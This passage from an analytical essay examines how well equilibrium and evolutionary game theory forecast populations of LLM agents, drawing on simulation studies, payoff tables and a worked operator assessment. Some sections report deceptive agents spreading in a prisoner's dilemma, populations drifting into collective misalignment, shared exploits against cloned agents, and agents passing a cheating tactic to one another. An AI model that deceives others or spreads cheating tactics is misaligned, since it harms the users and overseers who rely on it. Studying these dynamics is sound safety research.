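A later version kept Claude Haiku 4.5 but compared it with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and renamed the exploitative attitude "selfish". In one set of these runs, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini made up 66% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64 and 79% in the collective risk game, while selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 made up 6% in each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still slightly ahead only in the common pool game, with 36% to 31%. Willis and colleagues also changed the prompts and the copying rule between versions, so the new competitors may not be the only cause. Even so, a forecast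 of the dominant model based on the first result would have been wrong within months.

The forecast that large groups do badly held up better. Willis and colleagues measure welfare efficiency, which is where the population's total payoff falls between the worst possible total (0%) and the best (100%). In groups of 64, welfare efficiency was between 5% and 20% in the February version and between 4% and 23% in the later runs.

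They also varied the selection strength, which sets how strongly users respond to differences in payoff. When it is near zero, a user copies another half the time regardless of their payoffs, and when it is high, users copy almost anyone who earned more. The table gives welfare efficiency in the later version, with the share of agents that have the collective attitude in brackets. The middle column comes from runs with 16 games per generation instead of four, but Willis and colleagues found that this change made little difference.

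| Game and group size | Strength 0.25 | Strength 1 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71% (53%) | 63% (40%) | 49% (18%) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67% (26%) | 57% (19%) | 56% (24%) |
| Common pool, 4 | 83% (61%) | 90% (54%) | 94% (12%) |
| Public goods, 64 | 19% (23%) | 4% (10%) | 1% (4%) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26% (24%) | 23% (9%) | 24% (3%) |
| Common pool, 64 | 24% (36%) | 14% (20%) | 8% (6%) |

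Groups of 64 do much worse than groups of four at every selection strength. The mix of collective and selfish attitudes is far less stable across selection strengths than this gap, and it can be a poor guide to welfare. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection reduces the collective share from 61% to 12%, yet welfare efficiency rises from 83% to 94%. Willis and colleagues attribute this to selection favouring Gemini's model, whose selfish strategies manage the resource well in small groups. A forecaster who correctly predicted the spread of selfish agents would therefore have been wrong to infer that the resource would collapse.

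Group size can change how a population behaves as well as its level of welfare. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple coordination game in which a group can settle on a choice that differs from what its members prefer individually. City St George's reports in its announcement of the study that behaviour can change qualitatively as the group grows, so researchers need to test a range of sizes. A forecast checked on a dozen agents may fail for a thousand, even if the agents and the payoffs are the same.

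A population's history can also affect which equilibrium it occupies. De Marzo, a researcher quoted in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes populations of individually aligned agents that settle into misaligned states through conformity alone. Reversing the conditions that caused the shift does not simply undo it. An analyst who computed such a population's equilibria from current conditions alone could not tell which one it was in.

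### How long a generation lasts

The February simulations stopped when one type reached 75% of the population or after 200 generations. In the public goods game with groups of 64, a type reached 75% after 14 generations on average. With groups of four, no type reached 75% in any run of any game, so the "equilibrium" reported for those runs is the most common type at generation 200. The later version ran for 2,000 generations, which gives the population more time to settle but makes the result harder to apply to real agents.

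In the February version, seven eighths of the users copy someone in each generation, so a generation is roughly the time in which most users reconsider their choice of agent.

| One generation | 14 generations | 200 generations | 2,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 14 hours | 8 days | 12 weeks |
| day | 2 weeks | 7 months | 5.5 years |
| month | 14 months | 17 years | 167 years |

A generation could conceivably last an hour if agents copy each other's set-ups automatically. If people are choosing between products, a month seems more realistic. At that rate, only the 14-generation result falls within the working life of a typical version, and a forecast for the 2,000th generation would be about models that nobody has built yet.

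### Do newer models make outcomes worse?

The February version also claimed that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. Zúñiga Bolívar cites this claim as an apparent conflict with the persistence of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The claim is based on a comparison of models that differ in more than age. The older models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b, all open, while the recent ones came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Mistral 7b is also much smaller, and its strategies hardly changed when users asked for exploitation instead of collective behaviour, so part of its apparent advantage is that it barely followed the harmful instruction. The later simulations include only recent models, so they don't test the claim again.

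Newer models behave more as equilibrium analysis predicts when a game is played only once. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four one-shot social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. The newer models almost always defected, which is the equilibrium prediction, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

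### Early leaders and late leaders

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. Some agents met the same partner repeatedly, and others met new partners but could see their past behavior. In other versions, agents could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign contracts to pay each other for particular actions. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

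Equilibrium analysis does little to show which of these mechanisms works best. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome under every one of them if repeated encounters are likely enough to continue. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. In the experiments, the mechanisms had very different effects. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this average for reputation because those games have no fixed pairings.

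| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated encounters | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When encounters are repeated, models that cooperate with each other earn more and spread, so a test of the initial mixture would have underestimated how well repetition supports cooperation in the long run. Without a mechanism that supports cooperation, selection removes what little there was.

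The ranking of individual models can also change, even when no new model arrives and none learns. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial mixture and the second-lowest at the end. Its payoff fell as the models it did well against lost share.

This reversal is large, but it comes from one game under one mechanism. The ranking of the models changes much less when results are averaged over all four games.

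| Model | Contracts, equal shares | Contracts, after selection | Repetition, equal shares | Repetition, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

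Under contracts, the ranking changes only in that Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtakes Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to models that defect, a weakness that matters less once those models have lost share. Its initial average is also very uncertain (±0.29). Under repetition, the top two models swap places, as do the bottom two. An early ranking therefore looks like a reasonable forecast of which models will do well across many situations, but a much riskier one for any single game.

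### Agents that rewrite their strategies

In most of these simulations, an agent's strategy can respond to what happens within a match but doesn't change between matches. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests agents that are closer to ones that learn. All of them ran on the model Kimi-K2, but they had different goals: some maximised their payoff, some did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and others could deceive whenever it helped. Each agent wrote a program that could read the opponent's program before playing. After every set of ten rounds, both agents saw the results and each other's code, and could rewrite their own. Each pairing played ten such sets, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

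Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs from two games into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. The plain payoff maximisers took over from every mixed start in this game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the initial shares. The prisoner's dilemma forecast is more fragile, because a modest error in the estimated payoffs could move the boundary between the two outcomes past the population's starting point.

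The agents adapted to each other. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The programs became simpler over time in the prisoner's dilemma, where variants of tit-for-tat worked well, but in the Coin Game they became more complex until the last rewrite.

The replicator equation uses one payoff for each pairing, averaged over the agents' early and late programs. That would be a good approximation if the agents soon stopped changing, because most of the average would then come from their final behaviour. In the Coin Game, they were probably still changing after nine rewrites. Fifty rewrites might produce different payoffs and perhaps a different winner, so the forecast depends on how much the agents learn before users choose between them.

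### Learning, new releases and real deployments

None of these simulations runs learning and version selection together at comparable speeds. The program-writing agents come closest, but they finish rewriting before selection begins. A simulation of this harder case would let agents carry memories and copied tactics from one generation to the next while users are still switching between versions. The payoff table would have to change during the run.

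The simulations also leave out new model versions. In those by Willis and colleagues, users sometimes switch at random, which can bring back a type that had disappeared but cannot introduce one that was absent from the start. In the market built by Pilgrim and colleagues, new strategies could appear during a run, but only as altered prompts for the same model.

The existing strategy sets would make a test fairly easy. Researchers could start a population with the strategies that ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, forecast its future shares, and then add the strategies of GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 partway through. Varying when the new strategies are added would show how much of the forecast error comes from those strategies and how much from the population not having settled when they arrived. Zúñiga Bolívar lists populations that mix models from different companies as an open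 question.

The simulation studies also do not compare their forecasts with a real deployment, although long records of interacting agents exist. Hashemi and Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million posts and interactions by 32,000 language-model agents over a year on Chirper.ai, a social media platform for such agents. Their study did not test equilibrium forecasts, and an analyst using the data to do so would first have to decide what counts as a payoff on a social network.

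The agents tended to connect with agents similar to themselves (homophily), but the equilibrium calculation for aggressive and restrained agents assumes that they meet at random. If an extra tenth of each type's encounters were with its own type, aggression's advantage over restraint would fall from 0.5 − 2x to 0.25 − 1.8x, where x is the share of aggressive agents. The equilibrium share would then drop from 25% to about 14%.

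## How far forecasts and safety assessments can lean on equilibrium analysis

Researchers rarely publish equilibrium analyses of AI agents as forecasts of a particular deployment. More often they want to warn of a risk or compare two designs, and an analysis can serve either purpose even if it predicts the wrong population state. Critics reply that how a population changes matters more than where it settles, or that equilibrium is the wrong thing to measure even when a population reaches it.

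### The case for equilibrium analysis

Willis and colleagues suggest that system designers use their simulations to see which combinations of model and instructions tend to spread through imitation, and whether a deployment needs extra support for cooperation, such as a reputation system. They don't claim precision, and the simulations leave out brand loyalty, switching costs and everything else users care about besides payoff.

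In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner treat the survival of deceptive strategies as a safety question. If deception kept outcompeting cooperation, deployed agents might drift towards exploiting others, whatever their original objectives. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) worry similarly that the choices of developers, users and regulators can favour dispositions that nobody intended. They recommend evolutionary game theory for studying this selection pressure, but say theorists must still establish which of its concepts suit artificial agents.

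Much of this argument depends only on the payoffs. If 10% of agents are aggressive in the running example, aggression earns 0.3 more than restraint, so users who respond to payoffs will adopt more of it, even if the population never reaches 25%. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, also argue from incentives. They model the design of agents as a game between the people the agents act for, show that its equilibria can be collectively harmful, and propose mediation to realign the incentives, which exist whether or not the population has settled.

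Comparisons between designs can also be correct when the forecast of the population state is wrong. Suppose all agents revise together by exponential weights with a step size of 5.2, just under the stability limit, and an operator considers doubling the loss from a failed fight from 4 to 8. The equilibrium share of aggression falls from 25% to 12.5%. But the limit on the step size also falls, to about 4.6, so the share alternates between roughly 5% and 20% instead of settling. Clashes then occur in 2.1% of encounters, a third more than the new equilibrium implies. That is still far below the 6.25% under the old loss, and the average payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.41, so the analyst would have been right to favor the larger loss.

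Comparing designs by their equilibria doesn't always identify the better one. In the three-type marketplace with L = 2 and W = 1, agents earn more by cycling (nearly 0) than at the equilibrium (−0.33). An analyst comparing equilibria would reject that marketplace for one that gave every agent −0.1, even though agents would earn less there. Hammond and colleagues cite a more practical case from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Designers like this format because each bidder's best strategy is to bid their true value. But automated bidders that keep adjusting their bids can fail to converge to their true values, and the auction then loses this advantage.

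Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend evolutionary game theory as a tractable way to analyse societies of people and AI systems in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. Simple models have a decent record on one point, the large effect of a few artificial agents. Some models predict that a small fraction of unconditional cooperators can stabilise cooperation, and in experiments a few bots that behaved at random helped people coordinate on a network. According to the review, the models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may coordinate all of its own, and they omit the unprecedented rate at which AI systems can change their behaviour. The review also lists as an open question how to connect short experiments with long-run evolution, which forecasters need to know.

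Another defence is that capable agents might reach an equilibrium by reasoning. Two agents that knew the payoffs and could predict each other's reasoning might compute the 25% mixture and play it at once, in which case the limits on updating would not matter. This requires a great deal of shared knowledge, and in a game with several equilibria the agents would also have to pick the same one. Early evidence is mixed. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models coordinate extremely well when a game rewards similar actions, but are worse than people at staying different when it rewards divergence, as the running example does.

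Equilibrium analysis seems better suited to identifying risks to investigate than to establishing safety, because missing a real danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. The disappearance of deceptive agents from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Coin Game is weak evidence of safety because the result comes from only three kinds of agent in a two-player game. The takeovers by deceptive agents in their prisoner's dilemma have the same limitations but are still a good reason to investigate.

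### The dynamics as the prediction

Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, reject the idea that an equilibrium is a game's natural outcome. The usual informal justification for this idea is that players will eventually reach an equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras ask what one would observe if one ran the game as an experiment.

Their two examples behave like the Stag Hunt and the evenly balanced marketplace. Players reach the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game only if they start there, and in matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, play circles the only equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore propose that a game's outcomes are the states that keep recurring, even after small disturbances. In practice they approximate these states by the sink equilibria discussed earlier,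 attach a probability to each move inside the sink, and call the result a Markov–Conley chain. The forecast for a whole game is then a list of chains, each with the probability that play ends up in it.

This view has spread among researchers who study learning in games. Traditional equilibria may be "dynamically irrelevant" for modern learning agents, according to the page for *NExT-Game*, a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

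A correct account of the dynamics is better than an equilibrium, but it is hard to get. Papadimitriou and Piliouras leave open which probabilities to assign to the moves, and suggest equal ones as a starting point. Their chains also stay the same if every payoff is multiplied by ten. This is convenient for theory, but the same change divides the largest stable step size by ten, so we can't tell from the chain alone whether a population overreacts.

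To make a dynamic forecast, an analyst has to know how agents update and how strongly. Hammond and colleagues consider the intensity of selection crucial for predicting outcomes. They note that researchers can measure it, but that a measurement typically holds for one population and one domain. Without such a measurement, the forecast may be only a detailed guess. Records of real agents could help. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) studies thousands of agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026, with a complete record of what each one wrote and what it could see beforehand.

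Papadimitriou and Piliouras also dismiss time averages, because they think an experimenter should care about actual outcomes. That seems too strong for an operator who loses something in every clash.

### Harm on the way to equilibrium

A forecast of the final state can be correct and still miss the damage. In the common pool game of Willis and colleagues, one round in which everybody harvests intensively destroys a full resource for good. More generally, if a share c of the agents harvest with restraint and the stock is a fraction s of its maximum, next round's stock is

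s(1.5c − 0.5c²s).

Suppose the agents in the running example also depend on such a resource, aggressive agents harvest it intensively, and the contest between agents stays the same. If 25% of agents are aggressive, c is 0.75 and the stock settles at 44% of its maximum. If more than a third are aggressive, the stock shrinks towards zero.

If the population starts with a full stock and 60% aggressive agents, the stock falls to 6% after five rounds. Even if the population then jumped to its equilibrium, the stock would need another 16 rounds to recover to half of its equilibrium level. Agents might play five rounds in an hour while users take weeks to switch, so the service would already have failed by the time the 25% forecast came true.

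Hammond and colleagues use the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to show how fast a transient can be. The US market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, which left people little time to intervene. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. As of early 2025, however, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems.

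### A stable population with one shared weakness

An equilibrium may also be a poor measure of safety even when the population reaches it, because a forecast of which agent wins does not show whether that agent's policy prevents harm. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) separates the question of when an agent designed to minimise harm can displace one that seeks users' approval from the question of when the harm-minimising agent's policy is enough to prevent harm to the community.

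Agents that share prompts, training methods or tool controllers may also share a security flaw. *The Clone Game*, a paper from ICML 2026, shows that a population can have the highest possible welfare, zero regret and a zero "Nash gap" (no agent gains by switching strategy) while all its agents behave identically and a single successful exploit works against all of them. The attack model assumes that each exploit targets one particular behaviour.

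The first-come convention from the running example shows how this can happen. Once every agent follows it, average payoffs are as high as they can be, and no agent gains by switching or would have done better in hindsight. But every agent yields to whichever one appears to have arrived first, so an attacker that can forge timestamps wins the resource in every encounter. The same forgery would achieve nothing against the 25% mixture, because those agents ignore the order of arrival.

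If the analyst had included the forger in the payoff table, the convention would have failed the ESS test. But an analyst can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. An attacker may also want something outside the game, such as stolen credentials.

The paper's alternative measure, collision, doesn't require a list of attacks. It is the expected rate at which an exploit that works on one agent also works on another. In a single population, this is the probability that two randomly chosen agents behave the same way, which equals the sum of the squared shares of each behavior. For the 25% mixture, it is 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%.

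The probability that two agents are "the same" depends heavily on what is being compared. If every agent runs on one model and is aggressive a quarter of the time, two agents' actions match in 62.5% of cases, but a flaw in the model affects all of them. If the agents are instead split equally among four unrelated models that behave the same way, a flaw in one agent's model affects a second agent only 25% of the time. The equilibrium forecast is identical in both cases, so an operator would need to calculate this collision probability separately for actions, models and shared libraries.

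Gradient Institute, a research organisation, also raises concerns about shared models, listing "monoculture collapse" among six failure modes of multi-agent systems. It warns that when several agents agree, people may mistake a shared blind spot for independent confirmation. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues argue that shared parameters also affect which equilibrium learning reaches, because identical agents that receive identical updates stay identical. In the running example, two such copies could not become one that takes the resource and one that yields. They would be left with the symmetric mixture, which makes it easier to choose which equilibrium to forecast but gives each agent 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get by taking turns.

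*The Clone Game* proposes a remedy called Ecological Mirror Descent, which adds a bonus for rare behaviour to exponential weights and gives each agent a private niche. Across six matrix games with fixed payoffs, it lowered the average success rate of attacks from 61.3% to 47.2% and kept 94% of the welfare. Assuming those averages hold, the trade is worthwhile only if the damage from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, exceeds about 43% of the population's normal welfare (0.06/0.141). The paper also proves that regret stays low, up to a stated extra term, if the bonus fades over time, but the threat of attack may not fade with it.

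*The ecology of AI risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) moves further from game theory and derives three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems. Forecasters could use such indicators alongside an equilibrium forecast, since the two help answer different questions.

### A worked assessment of the 25% forecast

Suppose an operator wants to use the 25% figure to plan for the next six months. Serious new versions arrive every seven weeks. After an earlier release with pushy defaults, the share of aggressive agents took five weeks to fall from 40% to 30%. That fall takes 2.5 units of time in the replicator equation, so one unit is about two weeks and the relaxation time is a little over five weeks.

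The checks below are an inference from the results discussed so far, not an established standard.

| Check | Supports the 25% forecast | Defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity forecast | Average share of aggressive moves over six months | Share on a given day, the clash rate, or each version's market share |
| Settling time against release interval | Relaxation time shorter than seven weeks | Relaxation time of several release intervals |
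| Age of payoff data | Under two weeks | Over eight weeks |
| Update strength | Deviations from 25% shrink with each update | Deviations change sign and grow |
| Possible cycles | The payoffs have a potential, or nearly do | Best replies form a circle and nothing damps the cycle |
| Strategies left out | Known alternatives can't spread much in six months | A better-paid alternative, or one that ships as a popular default |
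| Worst transient | Losses that the service can absorb and reverse | Permanent damage before users react |
| Trigger for a new analysis | Named events that somebody monitors | A fixed review date, whatever happens before it |

About 27% of any gap between the population and its equilibrium remains when the next version arrives. If each release moves the equilibrium three percentage points up or down at random, the population will typically be about two points away from it, which is close enough for planning. This estimate assumes that the earlier fall came from users switching versions. If agents had instead learned restraint within long conversations, the fall could disappear when those conversations ended.

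If the ratings that users rely on for payoff data are four weeks old, the population overshoots and oscillates with a period of about 22 weeks. The swings shrink to about 6% of their size with each period, so a forecast of the six-month average still holds, but a forecast for a particular week might not.

The operator can test whether updates are too strong without knowing the step size. Suppose the equilibrium aggressive share is 25%. If a fleet-wide update takes the share from 31% to 22%, the deviation goes from +6 points to −3, so the update overshoots but the deviation shrinks. A move from 31% to 17% would take the deviation to −8, which means it is growing. These checks can't be treated as independent, because payoffs that are even one update old halve the tolerable step size.

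The first-come convention is an obvious candidate for a third strategy. Adding it does not create a cycle under slow updating, because the two payoff sums that test for a potential are both 0.5. It could still replace the mixture of the first two. From a 1% share, it would take about seven years to reach 10%. If a vendor made it the default for 10% of agents, its share would grow to about 22% after six months. The forecast would still be right about aggressive moves, which would make up 25% of the total, but wrong about always-aggressive agents, whose share would have fallen to 14%. The operator therefore has to decide first which of these shares to forecast.

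*Worst transient.* The operator should also ask what happens if a popular release makes 60% of the agents aggressive. From an initial share x₀, the total payoff that an average agent loses on the way back to equilibrium is

0.25 ln(x₀/0.25) + 1.25 ln(0.75/(1 − x₀)),

which comes to 1.0 for x₀ = 0.6. An agent earns 0.375 per unit of time at equilibrium, so the loss equals a little over five weeks of normal earnings. The six-month average also rises to about 31%. A service that lets agents retry failed jobs might cope with that. If the agents shared a resource like the one in the common pool game, this check alone would rule out relying on the equilibrium, however well the others went.

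The operator should redo the analysis when a version with new behaviour launches to a large share of users, when the prize or the cost of a fight changes, or when the aggressive share stays outside 20% to 30% for longer than a relaxation time. Detecting such a shift in the aggressive share requires enough data; a sample of 400 independent moves gives a standard error of about two percentage points. The operator should also redo the analysis when the agents' settings change. Hammond and colleagues cite a result by Leonardos and Piliouras in which changing how much learning agents explore abruptly alters the number and stability of a game's equilibria.

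Some triggers have to act before anyone can redo the analysis. Agents in the Google DeepMind study passed a cheating tactic to other agents in under half an hour, so a weekly report would have come too late. Hammond and colleagues suggest regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses set thresholds, much as trading halted temporarily in 2010. They also suggest limiting the size and frequency of learning updates and forcing developers to stagger them. Smaller, staggered updates would bring a population closer to the conditions under which the 25% forecast works.
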